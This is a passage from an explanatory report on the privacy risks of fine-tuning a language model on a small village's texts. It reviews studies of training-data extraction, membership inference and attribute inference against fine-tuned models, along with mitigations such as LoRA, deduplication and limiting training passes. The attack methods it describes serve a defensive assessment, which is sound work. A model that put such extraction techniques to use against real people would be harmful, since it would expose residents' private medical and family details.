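
$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,T}{\pi\,T + \pi\,W + (1-\pi)\,F} .$$

When the author is in the pool, the attacker picks the right person at rate $T$ and a wrong one at rate $W$. When the author is not in the pool, the attacker still names somebody at rate $F$. $F$ matters to an outsider searching the internet, because most candidates are irrelevant. In the village every text comes from a resident, so $\pi = 1$ and the last term is zero.

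### Words that only one person uses

Another method, described in *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (Boutet, Sénéchal and colleagues, 2025), leaves the text unchanged and limits what the model learns from it. An NER tool first lists the names and numbers, and a program then adds every word that appears in only one patient's records. During fine-tuning, the model still reads the listed words as context but is never trained to predict them. Every word it learns to predict therefore appears in the records of at least two patients, which the researchers describe as k = 2.

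In the hospital discharge summaries studied, 60% of the distinct words belonged to a single patient, but those words made up less than 3% of the running text, so excluding them removes little of it. The privacy score ran from 0, if the model predicted every identifier, to 1, if it predicted none. After 64 passes over the data, a model that fills in blanks scored 0.66 with ordinary fine-tuning and about 0.98 with the exclusion method. GPT-2, a small text-generating model, fell to about 0.80 when only direct identifiers were masked, because it learned the rare words that remained.

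They also tested whether an attacker could tell whose records were in the data. One attack guessed that a patient was included if the model predicted any of that patient's unique words. Its recall fell from about 0.7 to 0.1. A standard membership attack, which doesn't depend on particular words, did almost as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.59 compared with 0.61 for ordinary fine-tuning.

Protecting only single words also misses identifying phrases. Counting two-word sequences doubled the number of identifiers per patient, and models protected only at the word level still reproduced unique word pairs. Extending the list of identifiers to sequences of up to three words largely fixed this.

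The main results are for k = 2, and the researchers note that a larger k needs only a longer list. For k = 3, the list would include words that two patients share. The village would need at least k = 5, because the ferryman's four children may all repeat his saying, and it would then pass a rule that requires only two people. Zipf's law, a regularity in word frequencies, gives a rough estimate of the list's size. Under this law, about $1/(j(j+1))$ of the distinct words in a text occur exactly $j$ times. If the number of people who use a word follows the same pattern, the list contains $1 - 1/k$ of the vocabulary, which is half at k = 2 and 80% at k = 5. In the discharge summaries, the share was already above half at k = 2. Most of the running text would still be available for training, but the excluded words would include many dialect terms, field names and names of old tools, which a heritage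 assistant is meant to preserve.

The rule also checks each word or short sequence separately, so it can miss a story that belongs to one family but is made entirely of shared words. "River", "lends" and "give" are common words, and many residents may have written about the ferry, the mill and the flood of a particular year.

### What a neighbor still recognizes

Suppose the association also has a language model rewrite the generalized ferry story:

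> A man who worked on the water died saving someone else. His widow mourned for a long time and later married within his family. His children still repeat his warning that the river only lends.

After identifying details are removed from the text, an attacker on the other side of the country has almost nothing to search for, but a neighbor can still recognize the family. Only one man in the village died in the way described, and few widows there married a brother-in-law. The paraphrased text also keeps a turn of phrase that everyone in the village has heard the family use.

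People in a small community can often identify one another even after names are removed. *Designing privacy-friendly digital whiteboards for mediation of clinical progress* describes a simulation in which nurses saw a ward display that announced events without names, for example that a patient had new X-ray images. The nurses could usually tell which patient it was. One nurse had eight patients, who never had surgery at the same time. Nurses might do worse with several similar patients. *Lessons in co-creation* (2024), a study of sign language technology, reports the same difficulty in deaf communities, where people tend to know one another. One focus group participant mentioned working on an earlier project, and that detail combined with gender or country may have been enough to identify the person.

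Suppose all four siblings in the ferry story still live in the village. If the text keeps the drowning or the saying, only four residents could be the teller, one short of k = 5. If it keeps only the remarriage, and one other widow with three children in the village also married her brother-in-law, seven residents fit. Under k = 5, the association could therefore keep the gossip about the remarriage but would have to delete the history of the drowning and the saying. Deleting all three clues would leave little except that there was a ferry below the mill until 1968. That would remove about nine-tenths of the text, compared with 2.64% of characters under the heaviest redaction in the *AgentDoxx* tests.

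If a third of the 3,000 texts are oral histories, cutting them all this heavily would reduce them from 100,000 words to about 10,000. The assistant could then give the date the ferry stopped but not the reason, and the association could put the dates in a short timeline without training a model.

Keeping the stories whole and instructing the finished assistant never to name anyone would not help much, because a neighbor can identify a person from details such as occupation and institution. *AgentDoxx* told its attackers to protect privacy, and 58% of the answers that withheld the name still described such details.

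Hiding the teller is probably the wrong aim for this kind of text, because most of the village already knows whose father drowned. The association would do better to look for details that a neighbor doesn't know or that the family would not want an assistant to repeat. The *TuGeBiC* researchers deleted passages that revealed sensitive personal information, which here would mean deleting the sentence about the remarriage. Removing that sentence and the phone number leaves 68 of the 100 words. Those words still identify the family, so the association should ask the family first.

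Messages to the clinic need the opposite approach. A neighbor may know who wrote a message but not what was wrong, so the medical facts must be removed. Without them, the message teaches the assistant little more than how to write a polite letter, which a few invented letters could teach without exposing anyone.

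## How much of its training text a fine-tuned model can repeat

After cleaning, 68 of the ferry story's 100 words remain, and they still identify the family. If the association trains its assistant on them, someone may be able to extract them by typing the opening line. The risk depends largely on how often the model is trained on each text and how hard someone tries to extract it.

### Why fine-tuning on a small collection memorizes text

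A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. For a training text with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, this means lowering the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

A model that has memorized every training text has the lowest training loss. Savine (2024) notes this in *AI Safety*, a study of fine-tuned medical models, and adds that very large datasets mostly keep models from reaching that solution. A model trained on trillions of words does better by learning grammar and common facts, which help with every text. When a model is trained repeatedly on 3,000 short texts, it soon learns everything they have in common. After that, it can lower the loss mainly by memorizing their particular wording.

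Extra copies of a passage have much the same effect as extra passes over the data. If a resident ends each of ten messages with the same phone number and the association makes ten passes, the model trains on the phone number 100 times, but only ten times on a sentence the resident wrote once. Copies and passes aren't fully interchangeable, but their product, the number of exposures, is a useful rough guide to their combined effect.

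To repeat a long passage, a model must get every token right, so small gains in its confidence greatly increase the chance of an exact match. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.8, a randomly sampled continuation matches 50 tokens in a row about once in 70,000 attempts. At 0.9 it matches about once in 200, and at 0.99 about three times in five. A few more passes over the training data can therefore make a text that was almost impossible to extract easy to extract.

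### Measuring extraction

In the usual test, a researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training text, lets it write the next 50, and compares them with the original. The model always picks the most probable next token, which is called greedy decoding. In the uncleaned ferry story, the first 50 tokens end at roughly "They got the boy out, but not him." The story counts as memorized if the model continues, word for word, with the lamp on the landing, the marriage to Karl and the teller's age.

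The test requires exact wording. If the model wrote that the lamp stayed lit for "almost a year" instead of "a year", the story would not count as memorized, even though a neighbor reading it would still learn everything in it. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) found about three times as many memorized texts when they also counted close matches.

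Greedy decoding also gives the model only one attempt. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.9 to every correct token in a 50-token passage except one, where the correct token has 0.3 and a wrong one has 0.4. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token every time, so the test never finds the passage. Random sampling produces it about once in 580 attempts, which I write as $p$. The chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is

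$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

or about 82% for 1,000 attempts, which a short script could make overnight. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) reports how much this matters for 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, the internal mail of a collapsed US energy company. Greedy decoding extracted 3.07% of them from a model with 12 billion weights, and the highest rate under repeated sampling was 16.07%.

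In another respect the test favors the attacker, because it starts from the true opening of the text. *Memorization is Language-Sensitive* (Satvaty, Visman and colleagues, 2025) calls the result discoverable memorization and reserves "extractable" for text that someone can recover without having the data. A stranger will seldom know the first 37 words of a villager's letter, but a neighbor who helped write it might.

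An attacker who has the opening of a training passage can often identify the correct ending without having the original. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025, *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*) took 1,000 passages that each occurred once in a model's training data, generated 20 continuations for each, and kept the one the model rated most probable. With the better sampling methods, that continuation matched the original exactly about half the time. The passages came from a benchmark for extraction attacks, so the rate can't be assumed to hold for ordinary text. More elaborate ranking methods from membership inference improved the results little.

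In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tried to recover a chosen person's personal details from models fine-tuned on small private datasets. They found that even limited context about that person, which any neighbor has, could substantially raise an attacker's success.

### One pass over a million texts

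Borkar and colleagues measured memorization across six kinds of text. They fine-tuned each model in a single pass over a million 128-token sequences, then ran the 50-token test. They left out sequences the model could already complete before fine-tuning. The table shows the share memorized by Pythia, an open model with 1.4 billion weights, followed by results from a separate experiment with Qwen-2.5, an open model with 1.5 billion.

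| Collection | Pythia | Qwen-2.5 | Qwen-2.5 without the riskiest 10% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (FineWeb) | 0.015% | 0.039% | 0% |
| Books (PG-19) | 0.053% | 0.072% | 0% |
| Mathematics (OpenWebMath) | 0.31% | 0.86% | 0.01% |
| Computer code (The Stack) | 2.56% | 3.72% | 1.87% |
| Chatbot conversations (WildChat) | 4.09% | 4.87% | 2.90% |
| Enron emails | 4.59% | not tested | not tested |

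Much of the variation comes from repetition. In the chatbot conversations, the eight-token phrases in a typical memorized sequence appeared elsewhere in the data about 5,000 times in total. The total was about 100 for sequences that were equally easy for the model to learn but that it did not memorize. Emails and conversations contain many templates, and most sequences that the models did not memorize had no near-duplicates.

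The last column shows the effect of removing texts that a classifier, before fine-tuning, predicts a model will memorize. The classifier uses how well a text compresses, how probable it is under the original model, and how far one training step on it would lower its loss. Borkar and colleagues trained the classifier on the results of one fine-tuning run, used it to remove the riskiest 10% of new texts, and fine-tuned again. Removing a random 10% instead reduced memorization by 7% at most, so the benefit came from the choice of texts. The models' general abilities barely changed.

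A classifier trained on one collection also worked on most of the others, and one trained on a small model's results worked on larger models. Chatbot conversations were the hardest to rank, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.85 for Pythia when the classifier was trained on a different collection, compared with more than 0.9 for every other kind of text.

Larger models memorized more. On three of the collections, a tenfold increase in the number of weights multiplied the memorization rate by 2.5 to 6.8. If that pattern holds, an association that chose a model with 8 billion weights instead of 1.5 billion would get two to four times as much memorization.

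If the Pythia rates applied directly to the village's 3,000 texts, the model would memorize anywhere from none to 138 of them after a single pass. The upper end looks more relevant, since messages and minutes resemble email more than web pages. But the rates are a poor guide to memorization after ten or 100 passes, because each sequence in the study influenced the weights only once. The classifier's ranking may carry over better than the rates do, because a text that the model memorizes after one pass will presumably be among the first it memorizes when there are several.

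### Details that recur, and a model trained on one person's mail

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) measured how repetition affects the recovery of personal details from models whose original training data, a public collection called the Pile, included the Enron emails. Over 63 test runs, attackers recovered 3 of the 1,806 email addresses that occurred once, or about one in 600, and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times, or about one in four. An address recurs when, for example, it is in a signature that every reply quotes. Recovery of phone numbers rose similarly, from 1.4% for the least repeated to 26.3% for the most repeated.

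The rate for addresses hardly changed up to 13 occurrences and then climbed steeply. In the village, 13 can't be assumed to be a safe limit, because the Pile's models saw each address among a vast amount of other text and could forget it between occurrences, while a model fine-tuned on 3,000 texts sees the same phone number every few minutes. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) addresses the gap by setting how often sensitive details recur in the fine-tuning data, at six levels, instead of relying on the duplication already in a dataset.

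*The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes an older experiment on collections of text closer in size to the village's. Researchers separated the Enron emails by sender and trained one small model from scratch for each employee who had sent at least one secret, such as a credit card or social security number. Each person's mail came to between 1.7 and 5.6 megabytes, and the village's texts total about two. The researchers were able to extract three of the secrets, which took a few hours. These were simple models that predicted one character at a time, so the result shows only that a model can memorize extractable secrets from a collection this small.

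### Models trained on patients' records

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned two eight-billion-parameter models on the hospital records of 10,000 patients at Yale New Haven Health to suggest diagnoses. They used LoRA and kept the version with the lowest loss on patients outside the training set, a standard precaution against overfitting.

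A record counted as memorized if the model's continuation contained at least 30 consecutive tokens of the original. The fine-tuned Llama 3 model met this threshold for 2.3% of records when given their first 50 tokens, and for 28.2% when given 500. Before fine-tuning, the same model's rates were 0% and 7.2%, presumably because hospital notes use so many stock phrases that a model can guess some of them. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for about 21 of the 28 percentage points with 500-token prompts.

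The continuations also contained 3,192 identifiers that matched the patients' own records: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers had deliberately left identifiers in the training data. When they read 200 of the outputs by hand, they found 30 more identifiers that their detection software had missed, and 98 sensitive details that are not usually counted as identifiers. These included histories of substance use, family relationships and unusual treatments. Tools that remove identifiers would leave many such details in place.

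Li and colleagues also tracked one model after every pass through the training data. Memorization had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass, while diagnostic accuracy on new patients kept improving until the seventh. Between the seventh and tenth passes, accuracy fell and the memorization rate rose from 7.5% to 11.6%. Stopping at the most accurate version therefore limits memorization but does not prevent it.

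Making the model choose its words more randomly had little effect on these rates. The rates describe what a single output reveals, and an attacker can still extract more by collecting many outputs.

### Whether LoRA prevents extraction

Wang and Li (2025) report the most encouraging result for LoRA in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of four sizes on scientific papers for ten passes, with up to 20 copies of each paper. They had each model write 1,000 texts, prompted only with a start-of-text marker, and used a detector to check the texts for plagiarism from the training papers. After full fine-tuning on 20 copies, the detector found paraphrased passages in more than half of the texts. After LoRA, it found almost no plagiarism at any model size or number of copies.

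Researchers who prompted their models with the training text got less reassuring results. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) mixed 1,304 medical records from 296 patients into roughly 250,000 medical questions and flashcards. They copied some of the records ten times, fine-tuned models on the mixture, and prompted them with 10 to 500 tokens of each record. LoRA reduced memorization up to tenfold compared with full fine-tuning, with little loss of accuracy. The reduction was large for Llama 2 but smaller for Mistral, a model of similar size. When the researchers trained on all the data in one place, even the lowest memorization score after fine-tuning was more than ten times that of the same models before fine-tuning.

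Savine fine-tuned a model with LoRA on about 3,000 short medical texts, close to the village's number, making three passes over them. One text appeared 16 times. Given its first half, the model completed the rest word for word, even though the LoRA had a rank of one, the smallest possible, and only 262,144 trainable parameters. The model did this when it nearly always chose its most probable word, but not in the examples with more random choices. In a separate test, memorization increased with rank up to about 50, then leveled off.

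*Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) also used 3,000 training texts per model. Twenty passes with LoRA still produced substantial memorization.

| Study | Training texts | Passes | Prompt | What the LoRA model repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Li | Scientific papers, up to 20 copies each | 10 | Start marker only | Almost nothing |
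| Bossy and colleagues | Records of 296 patients among 250,000 other texts | 5 (data split among three institutions) | 10–500 tokens of a record | Up to ten times less than after full fine-tuning |
| Savine | About 3,000, one of them copied 16 times | 3 | First half of the copied text | The second half, word for word |
| Li and colleagues | Records of 10,000 patients | Up to 10 | 50–500 tokens of a record | At least 30 tokens in a row for 2–31% of records |

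The number of exposures can't explain why the results differ. Savine's repeated text had 48 exposures (16 copies over three passes), while the most duplicated papers in Wang and Li's experiment had 200. The difference more likely comes from the prompts. A model given only a start marker can write about anything, so it will rarely reproduce a particular training text, while the first half of a text directs it to that text. Model size may also have contributed, since Savine's model had seven billion weights and Wang and Li tested different numbers of copies on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million.

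The two kinds of test correspond to different users in the village. A resident who chats with the assistant about the weather is unlikely to receive someone's letter to the clinic by accident, but one who suspects what the letter says and types its likely opening is in the same position as Savine or Li and colleagues were in their tests. LoRA reduces that risk compared with full fine-tuning, but doesn't remove it.

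### How close these experiments come to 300 people

None of these experiments fine-tuned a modern language model only on texts from a few hundred people. The study by Bossy and colleagues used records of 296 patients, almost exactly the village's population, but those records were a small part of the training data, while the villagers' texts would be all of it. The models in *The Secret Sharer* each learned from one person's mail, but they predate current language models and were trained from scratch. Borkar and colleagues got their highest Pythia rate on the Enron collection, which consists of mailboxes from about 150 employees. But that collection supplied a million sequences, or several thousand per mailbox, compared with ten texts per villager.

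How much a model repeats also varies by language. Satvaty and colleagues took small models trained mostly on English and fine-tuned them on the same medical texts in five languages, for up to eight passes. The models repeated less verbatim in Dutch, Slovenian, Polish and Czech than in English, but a common form of membership inference worked better on the texts in those four languages. If the villagers write in a dialect, a low extraction score would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than it would be in English.

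### Training choices for the village

The association can reduce exposures before training starts by removing text that repeats for no useful reason. A simple program can list every phrase of eight or more words that occurs in several texts. Most of these will be signatures, attendance lists at the top of minutes, and standard greetings to the clinic. Deleting them barely affects the assistant's usefulness, and it removes the phone numbers and names that would otherwise appear most often in training.

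Limiting the number of passes is probably the next most effective choice, but it can make the model less accurate. Pon's veterans' assistant answered best after about 430 passes, and the Yale models were most accurate after seven. The association could save a version after each pass, run the 50-token test on all 3,000 texts, and accept a slightly less accurate assistant. Three passes would be a sensible starting point, but only if the repetition is gone, because three passes are still enough to memorize a text with 16 copies.

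LoRA is a better choice than full fine-tuning, and a low rank is better than a high one if the assistant's answers are still good enough. Savine found that memorization also depended on which of the model's matrices the LoRA changed, but the matrices that led to the most memorization were also those earlier work had found most useful for performance, so there is little to gain from choosing among them.

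Some simpler adjustments may also help. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* reports that joining texts into long blocks reduced LoRA memorization so much that too little remained to study. At about 130 tokens per text, the village's 3,000 texts would fill about 190 blocks of 2,048 tokens. If training updates the weights after every block, one pass takes about 190 updates instead of 3,000, which may be why this works. Bossy and colleagues reduced memorization by setting a much tighter limit on the size of each update, and accuracy improved too. They also had some success leaving randomly chosen tokens out of the loss.

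The association could also drop the texts flagged by one of the classifiers that Borkar and colleagues released. Dropping 10% would mean 300 texts, or one per resident on average. This removed about 40% of the memorization in chatbot conversations, the closest match to the association's texts among the collections they tested it on. But the sequences that models memorized after one pass were on average more predictable and formulaic than others, so the classifier would tend to flag standard minutes and polite letters before an unusual message about a pregnancy. A person should read the flagged texts and look separately for the messages that would do most harm if they came out.

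None of these choices comes with a guarantee, and the usual methods for removing duplicates miss the repetition that matters most in a small community. Suppose the ferryman's four children each contribute a 100-word account of the drowning, and the accounts share only the words "the river lends but doesn't give". A search for exact duplicates finds nothing. Borkar and colleagues' method for near-duplicates breaks each text into overlapping runs of five tokens and looks for pairs that share at least 80% of their combined runs. Counted in words, each account has 96 runs and any two accounts share two of them, an overlap of 2/190, or about 1%. Two 100-word accounts would reach 80% only if they differed in no more than about two words.

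After ten passes, the model has been trained on the story and the saying 40 times, although no text has a duplicate. The 50-token test may miss any resulting memorization, because the model could blend the four accounts into a version that matches none of them word for word.

Residents could find these repetitions better than software by listing the events that come up in more than one text. Events that many people describe are less of a problem. If 40 residents write about the same flood, the model will learn about it, but the flood doesn't single out any of them. A story told by four siblings is riskier because it is repeated often enough for the model to learn it, and too few people tell it to hide any one of them. The association could ask the family to choose one account. That would cut the model's exposures to the story from 40 (four accounts over ten training passes) to ten, or to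 three if the association also stops after three passes.

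## Private facts a model reveals without quoting its training text

Reducing repetition makes a model less likely to recite a letter, but the model can still reveal the letter's contents in new words. Suppose a resident, Anna Weber, once wrote to the clinic that her seizures had come back. If her neighbor gives the assistant Anna's name and date of birth and asks for a note to the clinic, it might write one requesting more epilepsy tablets. The 50-token test would find no match with Anna's letter, but the neighbor would have learned her diagnosis.

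Revealing private facts without quoting the training text is called attribute inference. Some papers, including *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026), use the term for a different attack, in which someone gives a model a person's posts and has it guess the person's age or location from clues in them. Any capable model can attempt that, whether or not it trained on the person's texts. The association needs to know what risk its own fine-tuning adds.

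### A fact about one person or a guess about the group

The assistant might mention epilepsy because it trained on Anna's letter, or because the prompt said that her doctor had told her to stop driving, which is common advice for people with epilepsy. Only the first reason depends on Anna's data. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) gives a similar example. A good clinical model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. But if it suggests tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain because the training data recorded that patient's tuberculosis, it is revealing a memorized fact.

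An attacker can guess an unknown attribute of a person using only data about similar people, which statisticians call imputation. The attacker takes the details $v$ already known about the person and picks the value $t$ with the highest probability $\Pr[t \mid v]$. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, measured how much access to a trained model adds. In one test, each attacker had to pick the 100 people in a set of Texas hospital records who were most likely to be Hispanic. With 5,000 similar records and no model, 62% of the picks were right. An attacker who could also inspect the model's internal workings got 64% right. With only 50 similar records, 24% were right without the model and 50% with it.

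The model helped attackers most when they knew little about the group, and much of what it revealed was about the group. Jayaraman and Evans found that in earlier attacks, which only query the model, attackers rarely learned anything they could not learn without it.

In a country with thousands of vets, a model may learn that vets often have back trouble without exposing any particular vet. But if a village has only one vet, anything the model learns about the village's vets is a fact about that person.

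### Comparing people inside and outside the training data

Researchers can test whether an attack relies on training records or general patterns by running it on people whose records the model trained on and on similar people whose records it never saw. If the attack works equally well on both groups, it relies on general patterns. Any extra success on the first group comes from training on their records.

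Ronaghi and colleagues built this comparison for six diagnoses: anxiety, depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), bipolar disorder, abortion and HIV. For each diagnosis, they selected 200 patients from the training data and 200 from outside it, and half of each set had the diagnosis. They matched the resulting four groups of 100 on age, sex and number of notes. The patients without the diagnosis are necessary because a model that mentioned depression in every note would flag every depressed patient without helping an attacker work out who was depressed.

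Tonekaboni and colleagues also describe a test that doesn't require data from people outside the training set. They change a personal detail in the prompt, such as age, and check whether the model still predicts the diagnosis. If a small change makes the prediction disappear, the model may have tied the diagnosis to one person, but if the prediction remains, the model is probably relying on a general pattern.

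Neither method works well in the village. All 300 residents are in the training data, so none are left for the comparison, and people from another village would differ in dialect, jobs and clinic. A prompt with a changed age may also describe another real resident, whose texts the model has also trained on. With 80 equally common ages and two sexes, changing a woman's age from 43 to 44 has about an 85% chance of producing such a match.

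### What a model trained on family-practice notes disclosed

Ronaghi and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion weights. Their 378,035 notes came from about 140 patients per practice. Before prompting the trained model to write a note about a patient, they removed medications that would reveal the diagnosis and excluded patients whose prompts already mentioned the diagnosis.

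GPT-5 labeled each generated note by whether the note attributed the diagnosis to the patient, but it inferred diagnoses from symptoms too readily. A person reviewed 1,084 labels based on symptoms alone and found that 890 were wrong. The published results use the corrected labels.

The table shows how well the notes distinguished patients with a diagnosis from those without it, measured by AUROC. The last column shows how much the average drops for matched patients outside the training data.

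| What the attacker knows | Average of six diagnoses | Abortion | HIV | Average gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, marital status, occupation, number of children | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.000 |
| The same, plus name | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.55 | +0.020 |
| The same, plus name and some medications | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 | +0.024 |
| Name, date of birth, last visit date, provider, practice location | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.82 | +0.223 |
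| Appointment details, plus the reason for the visit | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.81 | smaller than +0.223 |
| The same, plus the doctor's account of the illness | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.75 | smaller than +0.223 |

Adding a name and a medication list to the public facts helped the attacker only slightly. Appointment details helped much more, and part of a real clinical note did no better than those details. For abortion, the gain from training was 0.29, so an attacker would have scored about 0.62 on matched patients outside the training data. For HIV, the gain was 0.32, so an attacker would have scored at chance on matched patients. The HIV comparison is a little weaker because the researchers could not balance the sexes well between patients inside and outside the training data.

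AUROC can make an attack look more or less successful than it is, so it helps to see where the 0.91 comes from. If the attack's only scores are yes and no, many patients tie, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC then equals the average of two shares: the patients with the diagnosis who get a yes, and the patients without it who get a no. With appointment details, 76 of the 200 notes about training patients took a position on abortion. The published rates imply that these notes were right about 58 of the 64 patients who had had one and 11 of the 12 who had not:

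$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{58}{64} + \tfrac{11}{12}\right) \approx 0.91 .$$

The score excludes the other 124 notes. If they counted as a no, the attack would have found about 57% of the patients who had had an abortion, with an AUROC of about 0.78, and about a third of those with HIV, with an AUROC of about 0.67. The attack therefore missed many patients, but when the model did attribute an abortion, bipolar disorder or HIV to someone, it was right at least 98% of the time.

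The same prompts also produced a lot of copied text. When they included appointment details, 95.9% of the notes repeated at least 30 consecutive tokens from the patient's records. These notes drew on an average of 2.81 of the patient's earlier notes, so someone who knew about one appointment could extract text from others years apart. However, 36% of the matching tokens were template text, such as a standard line saying that a patient has no chest pain. Exact matching therefore overstates the harm in such records, but it also misses any diagnosis that the model discloses in new words.

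### The details a neighbor already has

A stranger would rarely know when someone last saw a doctor, but a receptionist knows every item in the fourth row of the table, and billing staff may too. In a village with one clinic and perhaps one doctor, everybody has the same provider and location. Neighbors know one another's names and birthdays and may have seen each other in the waiting room. A neighbor who doesn't know the visit date could use a short script to try all 250 or so working days in a year.

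Some of the jump may come from the layout of the prompts. The appointment details matched the opening lines of a real note, so they gave the model familiar formatting as well as facts about the patient. The prompts that contained only public facts ended with a generic cue to write a note. A neighbor who knew the same facts but not the layout might do worse. That would give the villagers little protection, since anyone who has written to the clinic knows how such messages begin.

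The reassuring result for public facts may not hold in the village. The study's 26,948 patients would average about 17 for each of the 1,600 combinations of sex, age and occupation in the village example, so a model given only those details could confuse many patients with one another. In the village, 83% of residents are the only person with their combination, so "a nurse of 43" can identify someone almost as well as a name. Removing names before training breaks the most direct link between a resident and a diagnosis, but an attacker can use the description instead if it stays in the text.

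*Hubble* (2025), a set of models trained with planted texts to study memorization, offers some evidence that attackers infer private details more accurately when they already know more about the person. Researchers inserted biographies into the training data of an eight-billion-weight model and tested whether an attacker could infer a missing personal detail. With 16 copies of a biography, the best attacks were almost always right, but they did much worse when the attacker had only the person's name.

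The same researchers also planted chat logs from users with invented personalities. The model did not favor the right personality when given a username, but it could pick out the username when given the personality. In a village, a neighbor could do something similar by describing an illness and comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each of 300 names.

#### Confirming a suspicion and searching the whole village

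An attack's reliability also depends on how common the diagnosis is among the people it targets. About half the patients in each of the study's test groups had the diagnosis, a far higher share than in any real population. Suppose the village assistant leaks as much as the clinical model did about abortion, so that an attack finds 57% of the people with a condition and wrongly names 1% of the others. If three of the 300 residents have epilepsy and someone runs the attack on everyone, it will find about two of them and wrongly name about three others.

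A neighbor who already suspects one person is in a much stronger position. If the neighbor thinks the chance that Anna has epilepsy is 50%, and the assistant then attributes it to her, the chance rises to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.57}{0.5 \times 0.57 + 0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 98\% .$$

People in a village are probably more often curious about one particular person than about everyone, and asking about one person gets a more reliable answer. Searching the whole village for people with a condition does a different kind of harm, because most of the people it flags don't have the condition and may struggle to prove it.

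#### How far the results carry over to 300 people

The clinical study's rates are a poor forecast for the village, partly because its notes kept their names and its patients all had sensitive diagnoses. The average of 140 patients per practice counts only those patients, so the practices were larger. The model also trained on all 192 practices together, a total population about 90 times the village's. The researchers did not test a finished chatbot, which might be more reluctant to continue a note or more willing to answer a question about a patient.

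Training for three passes may also have increased leakage. Error on new patients' notes was lowest after the first pass and rose after each of the next two, while error on the training notes kept falling. The results come from the model after the third pass, and a model saved after the first might have disclosed less.

Another study isolates the effect of population size better. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on coded hospital records from 228,508 patients. They added a random label, A or B, to the end of each record. Nothing else about a patient can predict this label, so a model that recovers it must have memorized something about that patient. The best AUROC for recovering the labels was 0.549, barely above chance. When they deliberately overfitted the same kind of model to 1,000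 patients, it recovered the labels almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. For patients outside the training data, the AUROC was 0.500.

The large model was also no more likely to predict depression for patients in its training data than for other patients. After prompts that were unique to one patient but contained little medical information, it predicted depression in 16.4% of continuations for training patients and 16.8% for patients outside the training data. Stibbe and colleagues note that such short prompts may miss some memorization. Their records also contained no names or free text, unlike those in the family-practice study.

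The overfitted model is evidence that training can attach an arbitrary fact to every one of 1,000 people, though not that a carefully trained LoRA would do so after three passes. But the association's data cover less than a third as many people, and a schedule like Pon's, with more than 400 passes, would bring the assistant much closer to the overfitted case.

### People who wrote nothing

The woman who told the ferry story agreed to share it, but her mother, her uncle Karl and the vet's boy, who may have moved to another town, did not. All of them could still appear in the assistant's answers.

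Email raises the same problem. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) describes Alice and Bob, who both let their email provider analyze their messages. When Alice writes to Bob about Carol, the provider learns a great deal about Carol, who never agreed to the analysis. The EU's data protection bodies wanted lawmakers to protect people like Carol too.

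Medical notes routinely describe relatives. Most of the text that Ronaghi and colleagues' model had memorized came from ten kinds of section, including family histories, and their examples include a father's diabetes and a sister's breast and ovarian cancer. If each of the village's 3,000 texts mentions two other residents, each resident appears in about 20 texts by other people, twice as many as they wrote. Anna would then remove only a third of the material about herself by withdrawing her ten texts.

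van de Weijer, Bassett and colleagues (2026), in *Imputing Parental Genotypes Through Mendelian Imputation*, recount a case in which a relative objected. Researchers at Virginia Commonwealth University sent a woman a questionnaire for a study of twins, and it reportedly asked whether her father had suffered from depression. Her father complained to the US office that oversees research ethics. The office found that the university's ethics board had not properly considered whether relatives were research subjects too. It also reviewed the board's procedures and found that the board had not adequately documented its monitoring of research. The university then had to suspend its research on people for a time.

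#### Predicting people from those around them

A model may also reveal something about a person whom no text mentions. *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) used the contact lists of a social network's members to predict the sexual orientation of people without an account. The method relied only on information about the people who had listed them as contacts.

Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, estimated how accurately an ideal algorithm could predict the next word in a Twitter user's posts. For the 927 users they studied, the posts of eight or nine frequent contacts were as informative as the user's own earlier posts. With enough contacts, the accuracy limit was about 61%, compared with 64% if the user's own posts were also available. The posts of randomly chosen strangers reached 51%, because much of any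 text is ordinary English, so the contacts added about ten percentage points. Predicting a person's words is also very different from learning a diagnosis. But the result suggests that a model trained without one resident's texts would still learn something about that resident's interests and way of speaking.

#### The Icelandic genetic database

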